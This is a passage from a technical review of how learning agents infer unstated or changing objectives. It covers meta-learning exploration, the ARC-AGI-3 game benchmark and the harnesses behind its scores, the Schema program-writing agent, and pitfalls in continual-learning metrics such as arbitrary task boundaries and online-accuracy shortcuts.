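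An agent that seeks surprise could also be attracted for ever to an unpredictable but irrelevant source of novelty, such as a television showing random noise. Steinparz and colleagues reduce this problem by having the observation model focus on features that help to identify the agent's own actions. Giving the observation bonus too much weight would make the agent do nothing but explore, but in one test a weight of 0.5 had almost no effect because the ordinary reward was still about 15 times as large.

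### How much carries over to a task-free stream

The methods that explore most cleverly also need the most preparation:

| Method | Preparation | Allows the objective to change while the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| RL², PEARL and VariBAD | Practice on many related tasks | No |
| DREAM | Practice on many related tasks with IDs | No |
| CV-ICRL | Records of other agents learning many tasks | No |
| Forced exploration in bandits | None | Yes |
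| Reactive exploration | None | Yes |

In meta-learning, the start of each trial is a boundary signal. The agent begins with a fresh memory or belief and can rely on the task not changing until the trial ends. VariBAD's belief becomes almost certain once it finds the goal, which is sensible if the goal never moves. PEARL's encoder ignores the order of its evidence, so ten successes with the left cupboard followed by three failures produce the same belief as three failures followed by ten successes. If the correct cupboard can change, the first sequence suggests that the left cupboard has stopped being correct, and the second suggests that it has become correct.

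The Bayes-adaptive framework can handle such changes if the belief update allows for a switch at each step. A designer could also train a recurrent agent on long trials in which the objective changes without warning. If neglected options sometimes became valuable, training could teach the agent to check them. But the agent would learn to expect changes as often as they occurred in training, and would check too often or too rarely if the real rate were different.

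Practice also limits which objectives the agent can discover. Zintgraf and colleagues acknowledge that if a new task falls outside the family used in training, VariBAD's belief update will be wrong and its policy may not respond suitably. A robot that has practised finding the right cupboard has learned to infer only one thing about what its owner wants. Mendez and Eaton's embodied learner would have to discover objectives that its designers had not listed in advance.

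### When reward is rare or hidden

Even a lack of reward can be informative. In VariBAD's grid, an empty cell rules out one possible goal. The evidence is weaker if the agent seldom receives feedback. Suppose the owner complains about a misplaced plate only 10% of the time and otherwise never comments. One complaint shows that the robot is using the wrong cupboard, but the absence of a complaint is only weak evidence that the cupboard is correct. Starting from even odds, the robot would need 28 plates in a row without a complaint to be 95% confident.

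If the objective can change, evidence that accumulates this slowly may never be enough to identify the current one. With a 1% chance of a switch before each plate, there is about a 25% chance of at least one switch during those 28 plates. The robot would do better to find a more informative action, such as reading a note or asking the owner.

An agent can also infer its objective without receiving any reward if it knows how something else it can observe relates to the objective. In DREAM, for example, rewards during training taught the agent that the colour on the sign determined which object to collect. In a new room, it could find out the colour before collecting anything.

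Without such a link, exploration can't identify the objective. A curious agent in Jelly Bean World could learn where items appear and what happens when it collects them, but if it never received a reward, it couldn't learn whether the red ones were good or bad.

Most environments contain more clues than this, but the agent has to know what they mean. DREAM learned to use one kind of sign by practising in similar rooms. An agent with broader knowledge might recognise a locked door, a score or an empty slot as a clue to the objective without such practice. ARC-AGI-3 requires this ability because its games come without explanations.

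## Language-model agents in environments that state no goal

Language models have some of this broader knowledge, since the text they learn from describes many games, tools and rooms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions in machine reasoning, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test whether models can use this knowledge. It is a collection of small video games whose rules and goals the agent has to discover by playing.

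*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes the format. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last action or select a cell. Nothing changes between its actions, so it can think for any length of time. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the agent gets no list of objects, no rules, no stated goal and no *shaped reward*, which would give credit for partial progress.

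The designers also left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". Players have to rely on more basic ideas: objects persist, shapes have symmetries, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals of their own.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is so easy that random play sometimes completes it, and later levels combine its rules with new ones.

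### From the first action to the goal

In a game called ls20, the player moves around a map carrying a symbol. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe enough of its rules to show how an agent might find the goal:

1. It tries each key and compares the grids before and after. The cells that move show what it controls.
2. It finds that it has limited energy, so it can't wander for long.
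3. It touches a marker, and the symbol it is carrying rotates.
4. It notices a similar symbol at another place on the map and guesses that the two have to match.
5. It rotates its symbol until they match, goes to that place and reaches the next level.

Only the last step gives direct evidence about the objective, so until then the agent has to guess it from how the game looks. The agent could also succeed by luck. Random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts, though the foundation's limit for random play is normally one win in 10,000.

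The later levels of ls20 keep the aim of matching the symbol but add new rules. Level 2 has refuelling stations that work only once, level 3 has a marker that changes the symbol's colour, and in level 5 the rotation marker moves. An agent that has already inferred the aim can therefore concentrate on these rules.

### What the agent knows from the start

The official prompt begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The agent therefore knows that it can win but not what winning involves, just as a person taking a card-sorting test knows that the aim is to hear "right" but not the sorting rule.

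According to ARC Prize's documentation, the agent also gets a list of the actions currently available. ARC Prize associates four of the numbered actions with up, down, left and right, but their effects vary between games. After each action, the interface returns the new grid, the progress so far, the number of levels needed to win, and a code for whether the game is unfinished, won or lost. The model may see less than this. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model receives only the current level and a text version of the grid after each action.

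After losing, the agent can only reset. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that a reset restarts the current level but can't take the agent back to a level it has completed. An agent can therefore repeat a failed experiment, but each reset counts as an action.

### How the score works

The score compares the agent's number of actions with that of people playing for the first time. Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, the baseline h is the action count of the upper-median finisher, such as the third best of five. An agent that needs a actions scores

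(h/a)²

for that level, with a small bonus for beating the baseline. It gets 25% if it needs twice as many actions as the baseline, and would get 1% if it needed ten times as many. Thinking is free, but every action counts, whether the agent is exploring or carrying out a plan.

Later levels have more weight, with level 6 counting six times as much as level 1. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so in a six-level game, an agent that passes only the first level can score at most 1/21, or about 5%.

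This makes the results harder to interpret, because slow progress and complete failure both lower the score. A model would score about 0.5% if it passed only the first level of every six-level game and took three times as many actions as the baseline. Official tests also stop the agent once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level, so an agent that was about to find the goal scores zero on that level, just like one that had no idea what the goal was.

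The human baseline is also higher than typical human performance. The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by people, but it accepted a game if just two of the ten testers finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

### From under 1% to 100%

The foundation divided the games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. Another 55 are semi-private and are for testing commercial models, and 55 more are fully private and are for the competition. The private games are harder, and their rules overlap little with the public games' rules. Scores on the public games are weaker evidence because developers can study those games in advance. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human solutions.

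Scores also depend on the *harness*, the software that controls what a model sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, compares two harnesses. The standard harness lets the model choose which notes to carry forward during a game. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores that the foundation released on 4 December.

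| Date in 2026 | Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Official | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Official | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 70.3% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | Standard | 81.2% |
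| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Provider adapter | 100% |

At launch, the four leading models the foundation tested each scored 0.5% or less. By September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels.

The open competition is harder in some ways because entrants have to run their systems offline. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) gives the limits as one graphics processor and nine hours, which rules out the commercial models in the table. The research group Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, but nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. At the halfway stage, Tufa Labs had led with a small open model that, according to ARC Prize (2026), played by writing and running Python.

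*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, which is separate from the final ranking. The entry uses a compressed open model with 176 billion parameters. Each agent tests its hypotheses about a game with short batches of actions. It then writes the confirmed rules, the rejected hypotheses and any reusable scripts to files, which it can consult after its context fills up.

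The agent in Frieder's system chooses its experiments by reasoning about what it doesn't yet know. It has no learned exploration policy, unlike VariBAD and DREAM, which had to learn how to explore through practice. The system also doesn't train any weights on the test games.

### Remembering earlier reasoning

In May, the foundation analysed 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored under 1%. It attributed the low scores to three recurring kinds of error, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. OpenAI then examined runs by its newer GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that much of the confusion came from the harness.

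The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold at most 42 grids. In a long game, the model would lose the evidence from the early levels.

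OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning in the history and replaced deletion with *compaction*, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text as before.

With the original harness, the model had to recompute its belief about the game at every step from a record that kept losing its oldest entries. Retaining its reasoning let it update its previous belief instead, and compaction let it keep its conclusions after the raw evidence was gone.

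OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, and it tested this change only on the public games. But the foundation later found a similar effect in its own tests on the semi-private games. GPT-6 Astra improved by 37 percentage points with the provider adapter, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon went from 49.8% to 97.5%.

GPT-6 Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort also suggest that memory was the main obstacle. With the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every level from medium up. More reasoning seems to have partly made up for the lost memory, and to have added little when memory was retained.

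### Writing the rules as a program

Notes can be vague, and an agent may not notice when one contradicts another. Schema, the system from Zeng and colleagues, has the model write its understanding of the game as a program P instead. The program predicts what each action will do:

(ô_t+1, z_t+1) = P(z_t, o_t, a_t).

Here o_t is the current grid, a_t is the action and ô_t+1 is the predicted next grid. The program's internal state z_t holds information that the grid doesn't show, such as what happened earlier. Schema's work has four parts:

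1. **Hypothesise.** The model writes or revises the program, including its guess about what completes a level.
2. **Check.** Schema runs the program on every action so far and lists the predictions that were wrong.
3. **Plan.** The model searches inside the program for actions that reach a goal or test an uncertain rule. This uses no actions in the real game.
4. **Act.** Schema carries out the plan one action at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction.

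In level 3 of ls20, for example, the program predicted that the symbol would stay orange, but it turned blue. Schema cancelled the rest of the plan and returned the unexpected result to the model, which could then add the new rule.

With Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2% on the public games. The same model scored 58.7% in Claude Code, a general programming harness that also let it run code and keep notes. Schema finished all 25 games and used 57% as many actions as the human baseline. A program that fits the evidence lets the agent test hundreds of routes without taking any actions in the game, so it explores less and wastes fewer moves.

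Zeng and colleagues then removed one part of Schema at a time, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest public games:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.9% |
| No check against the history | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Notes instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stopping after a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

The biggest loss came from continuing a plan after a prediction had proved wrong. In level 2 of the game ls20, the agent assumed that refuelling stations were reusable. It continued for 42 actions after the first sign that the assumption was wrong, went back to a used station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, this version took 58% of its actions after a wrong prediction within the same plan.

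The check against history catches a different mistake, in which a revision breaks rules that worked before. In another game, a revision made the program better at predicting the current level but reduced its agreement with the whole record from 97.7% to 65.2%. Without the check, the agent had no warning of this. Breaking old rules in this way resembles forgetting, although the model's weights never changed.

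The foundation doubts that specialised harnesses show much about general ability. When it had researchers build harnesses around three public games, the results on the other games were erratic. With such a harness, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 rose from 30% to 100% with the company's AVO harness.

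Results on other tests make it less likely that Schema works well only on ARC-AGI-3. DiG-bench consists of text games with hidden rules and win conditions. In one, the player can ask whether chosen strings of letters satisfy a secret rule, then has to classify new strings and loses a life for each mistake. Schema used the questions to distinguish between possible rules before it risked any lives. With GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, Schema won 19 of the 21 public games and lost 34 lives. The same model in a basic harness won 11 games and lost 96 lives.

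Newer models may also do some of this without help. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking them. It won 19 games on DiG-bench at maximum effort in the basic harness, so Schema's 21 was only a small improvement.

### How close this comes to task-free learning

The results on ARC-AGI-3's private games are strong evidence that an agent can infer an objective by acting. Agents aren't told what counts as success, and one that tried everything would use too many actions to score well. In earlier research, agents that explored deliberately could find a goal only within the family of tasks they had practised on, whereas each ARC-AGI-3 game is meant to be unlike the others.

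It is less clear how much the models had practiced on similar games. The foundation warns that developers could generate many such games and train on them, as it believes happened with earlier versions of the test. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months could partly reflect such training. Even so, the models had to work out the rules and aim of each private game themselves.

ARC-AGI-3 still gives the agent information that a task-free learner would lack. When the level number goes up, the agent learns that it has succeeded and that a new situation is beginning. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* that a stream has no tasks until someone divides it up. In ARC-AGI-3, the designers have already divided the stream into games and levels.

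The objective also doesn't change unannounced. The foundation designed later levels to build on what the player learned in earlier ones, so an agent can safely treat its discoveries as permanent. If the goal in ls20 began to accept only upside-down symbols halfway through a level, Schema would detect the change on its next attempt, because its program would predict a win that didn't happen. When the rules are exact, one wrong prediction shows that the program is wrong, so there is no trade-off between false alarms and delay in detecting a change.

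Finding the right correction would be harder for Schema. Its check favours a program that explains the whole record, and no fixed rule about the symbol could explain both halves of the level. The model would need a hidden variable for which rule was in force. The program's internal state could hold one, but the agent would have to propose it. If the feedback were also wrong 5% of the time, as with the unreliable card-sorting examiner, even the true rules would fail the check.

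Ye's test with the three groups of software tools is closer to this problem, because it switched which group was reliable without telling the agent. GPT-5.5 usually called the newly reliable group, although it scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3. An agent's ability to discover an unfamiliar goal may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it notices that a familiar goal has changed.

ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't test whether an agent keeps its skills over a lifetime. The notes in the standard harness last for one game, and the scoring doesn't reward an agent for what it learned in another game. The models' weights don't change as they play, so they can't suffer catastrophic forgetting in the usual sense. They can still lose their record of the current game, and whether they do depends largely on the harness.

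In *Continual Harness*, Karten describes an agent that keeps learning without ever resetting. It stores memories, writes reusable skills and rewrites its own prompt. The agent started two Pokémon games with no memories or ready-made tools, and Karten later tried it on ARC-AGI-3.

MazeBench, a single connected world of 256 rooms and 100 gems, gives better evidence about long-term memory. The agent has to discover how lifts, bridges, springs and other devices work. Zeng and colleagues ran Schema with GPT-6 Astra there for 36 hours and 27,819 actions. The agent collected 33 gems and visited 139 rooms, slightly more than the median of the 50 best human players. After 20,673 actions, it had 30 gems, while the same model in OpenAI's Codex harness had 23.

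Schema learned early that a player on ice keeps sliding until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, after compacting its history at least 20 times, it used this rule in a new room. It added the room's layout to its program, found a 38-action route to a gem and followed the route with no wrong predictions. This is good evidence that a program can preserve knowledge through a long stream, though it comes from one run. The world's rules stayed the same throughout, so the agent never had to decide whether a rule it had learned earlier was still true.

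## What existing tests measure

The usual measures of continual learning need separate tasks. *Forgetting*, for example, is usually the drop from a learner's best accuracy on a task to its accuracy on that task at the end of the stream, averaged over every task but the last. ARC-AGI-3 is already divided into games and levels, but for a stream like a robot's working day, someone has to decide where each task begins and ends, even if the learner never sees the boundaries.

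Korte and colleagues argue that there is no single right level of detail for describing behaviour. "Moving about", "running" and "extending a leg" are all reasonable descriptions of the same behaviour.

The choice can decide the result. Suppose a card sorter sees 40 cards for which the three rules all give different answers. The rule is colour for the first ten cards, shape for the next ten, then colour for ten and shape for ten again. By the end of each run, the sorter follows only the current rule. A tester checks the sorter on each task's cards without giving feedback.

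If the tester puts a boundary at every change of rule, there are four tasks. At the end of the stream the sorter is using shape, so it gets every card in both colour tasks wrong, although it got them all right earlier. Forgetting is 100 points on each colour task and 0 on the earlier shape task, an average of 67 points. If the tester instead makes two tasks of 20 cards, each half colour and half shape, the sorter scores 50% on the first task both when that task ends and at the end of the stream. Measured forgetting is then zero, although the sorter did the same thing in both cases.

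Korte and colleagues predict this whenever training ignores the boundaries. Moving the boundaries then can't change the learner's error on any example, but it can change measured forgetting, because forgetting is measured by comparing segments that someone chose.

### Different divisions, different winners

Korte and colleagues trained a small network, the student, to imitate a teacher network whose weights moved gradually along a fixed path. They took 5, 10 or 50 points on the path as tasks and divided 10,000 training examples equally among them. After the student had trained on the whole stream, they measured its error on each task.

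With more tasks, the student did worse on the tasks least like the final task and better on those most like it, even when the similar tasks came much earlier. Reversing the order reversed the pattern. Shuffling the tasks removed any link between a task's place on the path and how well the student retained it.

Changing the division into tasks also changed the training data, because the teacher stayed fixed within each task. A student with five tasks trained on five versions of the teacher, compared with 50 versions for a student with 50 tasks. The experiment therefore shows that the way a designer builds tasks from a stream matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of moving boundaries over the same data.

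Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, tested the effect on a stream of 40 weeks of real traffic from a Czech internet provider. A network had to predict the average duration of connections ten minutes ahead. They divided the stream into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days and compared four methods. One method, learning without forgetting, trains a network to keep giving its old outputs while it learns from new data. Lower numbers are better throughout the table, and a negative number means that error on old tasks fell.

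| Method | Error, 9 days | Error, 30 days | Error, 44 days | Forgetting, 9 days | Forgetting, 30 days | Forgetting, 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 5.71 |
| Replay | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 | 0.20 | −0.01 | 2.15 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.27 |
| Learning without forgetting | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.54 |

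Elastic weight consolidation had the highest error with 9-day tasks and the lowest with 44-day tasks. Replay appeared to cause more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning with 9-day tasks, but less than half as much with 44-day tasks. The differences on the shorter tasks are small and could be noise, but a researcher who tried only one task length could easily have recommended the wrong method for another.

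The jump in error at 44 days is harder to interpret. Filat and colleagues divided the quantity to be predicted by its largest value in each task's training data, so the scale of the error also depended on how the data was split into tasks. This doesn't affect comparisons between methods within one column.

They also propose a check to run before training. It moves each boundary by up to a day and measures how much the pattern of differences between tasks changes. The average change was 0.12 for 9-day tasks, 0.08 for 30-day tasks and 0.06 for 44-day tasks. The 44-day division was the most stable, yet it gave the most unusual results. A low score means that small shifts in the boundaries barely change the pattern, but a different task length could still lead to different conclusions.

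### Scoring well by repeating the last label

*Online accuracy*, the kind of score OSAKA uses, needs no task boundaries because it counts every prediction in the stream. But when neighbouring examples tend to have the same label, a learner can score well without looking at the examples.

Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, showed this with a classifier that ignores the images and predicts the most common label among the last few examples. They tested it on two large collections of photographs in the order in which they were uploaded. The task was to identify which of 10,788 landmarks a photograph shows in one collection, and where it was taken in the other. The classifier scored 50% on landmarks, by repeating the previous label, and 17% on locations. Random guessing scored 0.01% and 2%. Presumably people often upload several photographs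 of the same place together.

A network can learn the same trick. Hammoud and colleagues built one, OverAdapt, that keeps its pretrained features fixed and trains only its last layer, always on the newest images. Its online accuracy on landmarks was 82%, over 30 points above the best published method they compared. But at the end of the stream, it correctly labeled only 5% of test images drawn from the whole period. A network trained on random samples of all past images scored 34% online and 42% on the final test.

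They propose measuring *near-future accuracy* instead, which tests the learner on an example some distance ahead rather than on the next one. They use the shortest distance at which the image-blind classifier does no better than chance, which was 256 images for landmarks and 16,384 for locations. On landmarks, OverAdapt's score fell by about 70 points, to below that of the network trained on random samples, which scored about the same as before.

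Leaving a gap between the last known label and the test item works well for photographs of landmarks, where the image determines the answer and the previous label is a shortcut. It would be a poor test of task inference, because the gap also removes legitimate evidence about the hidden context. If the sorting rule changes before each card with probability 0.1, the last known rule has only a 38% chance of applying 16 cards later, so even a perfect sorter would score little better than one who guessed the rule.

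Card sorting avoids the shortcut in another way. With a well-shuffled deck, the correct pile for one card doesn't help predict the correct pile for the next, so a sorter who ignores the cards and repeats the last correct pile is right only 25% of the time. But the rule carries over from one card to the next. A sorter who sees only the current card can average at most 56%, so one who does better over a long stream must combine the card with the history. A test of task inference can use both figures as baselines and needs no gap.

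### How task information leaks in

Tests that claim to withhold task information often supply some of it indirectly:

- Separate replay buffers: 3RL needs to know when a task ends so that it can keep old and current experience apart. Caccia and colleagues suggest sampling recent experience more often instead, which would need no boundary signal.
- A labelled batch at test time: in the final tests by He and colleagues, every example in the labelled batch came from the right task. In a real stream, some recent examples may come from the previous task.
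- A fixed number of heads: one of the agents that Caccia and colleagues compared with 3RL has several output heads and uses the most confident one, so it needs no task label. But they gave it exactly as many heads as there were tasks, which an agent in an open-ended stream couldn't know in advance.
- Episode resets: LILAC could rely on the task staying the same until the end of each episode.
- Tuning over the whole lifetime: if a designer tries several assumed switch rates on a complete stream and reports the best result, the winning setting reveals how often tasks change.

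*Position: Lifetime Tuning Is Incompatible with Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi et al., 2024) objects to choosing settings on the same streams used to report results. A fairer procedure is to choose the settings on some streams and report results on others, though this still assumes that the new streams change about as often as the old ones.

These leaks affect different conclusions. Separate buffers help an agent retain old skills during training, but they don't identify the current task during a test. 3RL's results are therefore better evidence that an agent can infer its task from recent rewards than that it can protect its skills without boundary signals. A labelled test batch makes task inference easier but doesn't help the learner protect its skills, so it weakens the evidence for task inference instead.

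Meinert and colleagues propose that an episode boundary matters if the learner uses it as a signal, or if a reset restores an earlier state, lets the agent repeat a situation or erases the consequences of its actions. If none of these conditions holds, a researcher can record one long run as several episodes without affecting the test.

### Telling forgetting from failed inference

Caccia et al. report an agent's average performance on the task it is currently learning (*current return*) and across all tasks (*global return*). He et al. emphasise how quickly performance recovers when an old task returns. None of these measures always shows whether a learner has lost a skill or has failed to recognise when to use it.

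Three hypothetical sorters face each rule in runs of 50 cards, again using cards that each rule would sort differently. After each rule change, a sorter gets every card wrong until it recovers. The final test uses equal numbers of cards from each rule and gives no feedback.

| Sorter | Accuracy during the stream | Cards needed to recover | Final test, rule hidden | Final test, rule announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
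| Keeps every rule, identifies the current one quickly | 96% | 2 | 33% | 100% |
| Keeps every rule, identifies the current one slowly | 80% | 10 | 33% | 100% |
| Keeps only the latest rule, relearns the others | 80% | 10 | 33% | 33% |

Until the tester announces the rule in a sorting test, a learner that is slow to infer the rule looks the same as one that has forgotten how to apply it. If the rule is hidden and there is no feedback, even the best learner scores only 33%, because it has nothing to infer the rule from. A low average across all tasks is therefore weak evidence of forgetting unless the learner could find out which task it was on.

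Testing a learner with and without the task label separates forgetting from failed task inference, as it did for CN-DPM. If accuracy is below its original level even when the learner is given the label, that drop is forgetting. Any further drop without the label is failed inference.

Some learners cannot use a task label. With OWL, a tester can instead check each task's head directly, then see whether the agent finds the right head from its rewards. Meinert and colleagues say this design distinguishes a lost policy from a failure to identify the objective.

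For other agents, a tester can compare how fast the agent recovers on an old task with how fast it learns a new one of similar difficulty. If the speeds are the same, the recovery is no evidence that the agent remembered anything. This control would strengthen the experiment with permuted digit labels.

Recovery time also ignores how much reward is lost while the agent works out what has changed. Suppose the kitchen robot needs five plates to discover that the correct cupboard has changed. Compared with a robot that already knows, it loses 2 in total if it leaves those plates on the worktop (0.4 each), and 5 if it puts them in the wrong cupboard. Total reward lost after each change captures this difference and includes the reward lost to checks that turn out to be unnecessary. Like recovery time, it doesn't show whether the loss came from forgetting or from slow inference, so the agent still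 needs to be tested with the label supplied for comparison.

Meinert and colleagues describe a *stability gap*, in which performance on old tasks drops sharply when a new task begins and later partly recovers. Testing only at the end of each task misses this drop. They recommend tracking performance throughout each transition and checking late in the agent's life whether it can still learn something new.

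### Which tests hide the objective

Many tests of continual reinforcement learning change the objective but tell the agent what the new one is. These examples come mainly from the review by Meinert and colleagues:

| Test | What the agent has to go on | Resets |
|---|---|---|
| Continual World, a sequence of robot-arm tasks | The task label | Yes |
| CHORES, part of a suite called CORA | The current objective, stated | Yes |
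| Lifelong Hopper and Ant, simulated walking robots | The current reward function | No |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Only its own experience, but the goal stays fixed within a game | Yes |
| Jelly Bean World with changing rewards | Only its own experience | No |
| Forager, a grid world for foraging | Only its own experience | No |

To do well on any of the top three, an agent has to learn how to reach each goal, and perhaps to remember the way, but it doesn't have to infer which goal applies.

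Jelly Bean World and Forager come closest to the problem in this report's title, because the same item can be worth collecting at one time and not at another. In Forager, agents with a recurrent network or a running trace of recent rewards recovered some of the information missing from the current view. Meinert and colleagues point out that Anand and Precup's test of PT-DQN in Jelly Bean World measured the rate of reward but did not measure retention separately. A high rate shows that the agent adapted, but not whether it remembered the old values or learned them again.

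### Ten abilities in one lifetime

Meinert and colleagues want tests in which the stream is task-free, no reset undoes what the agent has done, and the agent learns *online*, so that new evidence can keep changing its behaviour. The agent can learn by updating either its weights or its memory.

This protocol is the first of their ten *desiderata*, or desirable properties. The others are:

- keeping old abilities while remaining able to learn
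- working within fixed limits on memory and computation
- organising computation in reusable levels
- choosing what to sense
- remembering over long periods and linking actions to delayed results
- learning useful things before any reward depends on them
- predicting the consequences of actions
- weighing competing outcomes
- coordinating several plans at once

They know of no published evaluation in which one agent shows all ten abilities. Their review is selective, and they present the list as an opinionated guide, not as a definition of continual learning. Several of the abilities have good solutions on their own, and PT-DQN's run in Jelly Bean World met all three conditions of the protocol. But separate tests can't show that the abilities work together, because learning to do one thing may damage the ability to do another.

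### A proposed world of beans and light

Meinert and colleagues propose a world based on Jelly Bean World to test several of these abilities together. The agent sees a 25-by-25 patch of a large grid and its own levels of satiety and hydration. It earns up to 1 point per step for standing in bright light, which moves slowly across the world. There are four kinds of bean. The first restores satiety, the second restores hydration and the third deducts 10 points. The fourth, a salty bean, gives more satiety than the first but reduces hydration ten steps later.

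Both levels start at 100 and fall by 0.1 per step. The agent receives a penalty only when a level drops below zero, which takes 1,000 steps if it eats nothing. Until then, knowing which beans restore hydration brings it no reward. Meinert and colleagues would record which bean the agent eats first when a shortage begins, how long it takes to recover and how large the total shortfall is. The total shortfall is close to the reward the agent loses while finding out which bean it needs.

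The world would test whether an agent can discover an unstated objective. Nobody tells the agent that light is good or that thirst will eventually hurt, and its early experience shows only part of what earns reward. The agent would also have to remember things it can't see, such as which bean it is carrying.

But it would not test whether the agent notices that the objective has changed, because the rules for earning reward stay fixed. As the agent travels, it enters regions where familiar beans have different colours, but each colour always means the same kind of bean. Once the agent has learned a colour, it can tell what the bean does by seeing it. The display also shows the agent's satiety and hydration, so its changing needs are visible. The single-input assumption therefore holds for much of what the agent has to decide.

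The benchmark is still a proposal. Meinert and colleagues have not compared agents on it or settled how long a run should last. They expect that a large language-model agent could solve it, perhaps mostly by using knowledge from earlier training. They therefore ask researchers to disclose an agent's earlier training, and they regard failure as more informative than success.

With a small change, the world could test whether an agent can infer its objective: two colours of bean could occasionally swap effects without any signal. The right action for the same bean would then change over time, and the agent would have to use recent experience to decide whether to eat it. If the swaps later reversed, a tester could measure how much reward the agent lost after each change. The tester could then repeat the run with a visible sign of which version was in force, using an agent that had learned to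 read the sign, to separate the loss caused by forgetting from the loss caused by not knowing which version applied.
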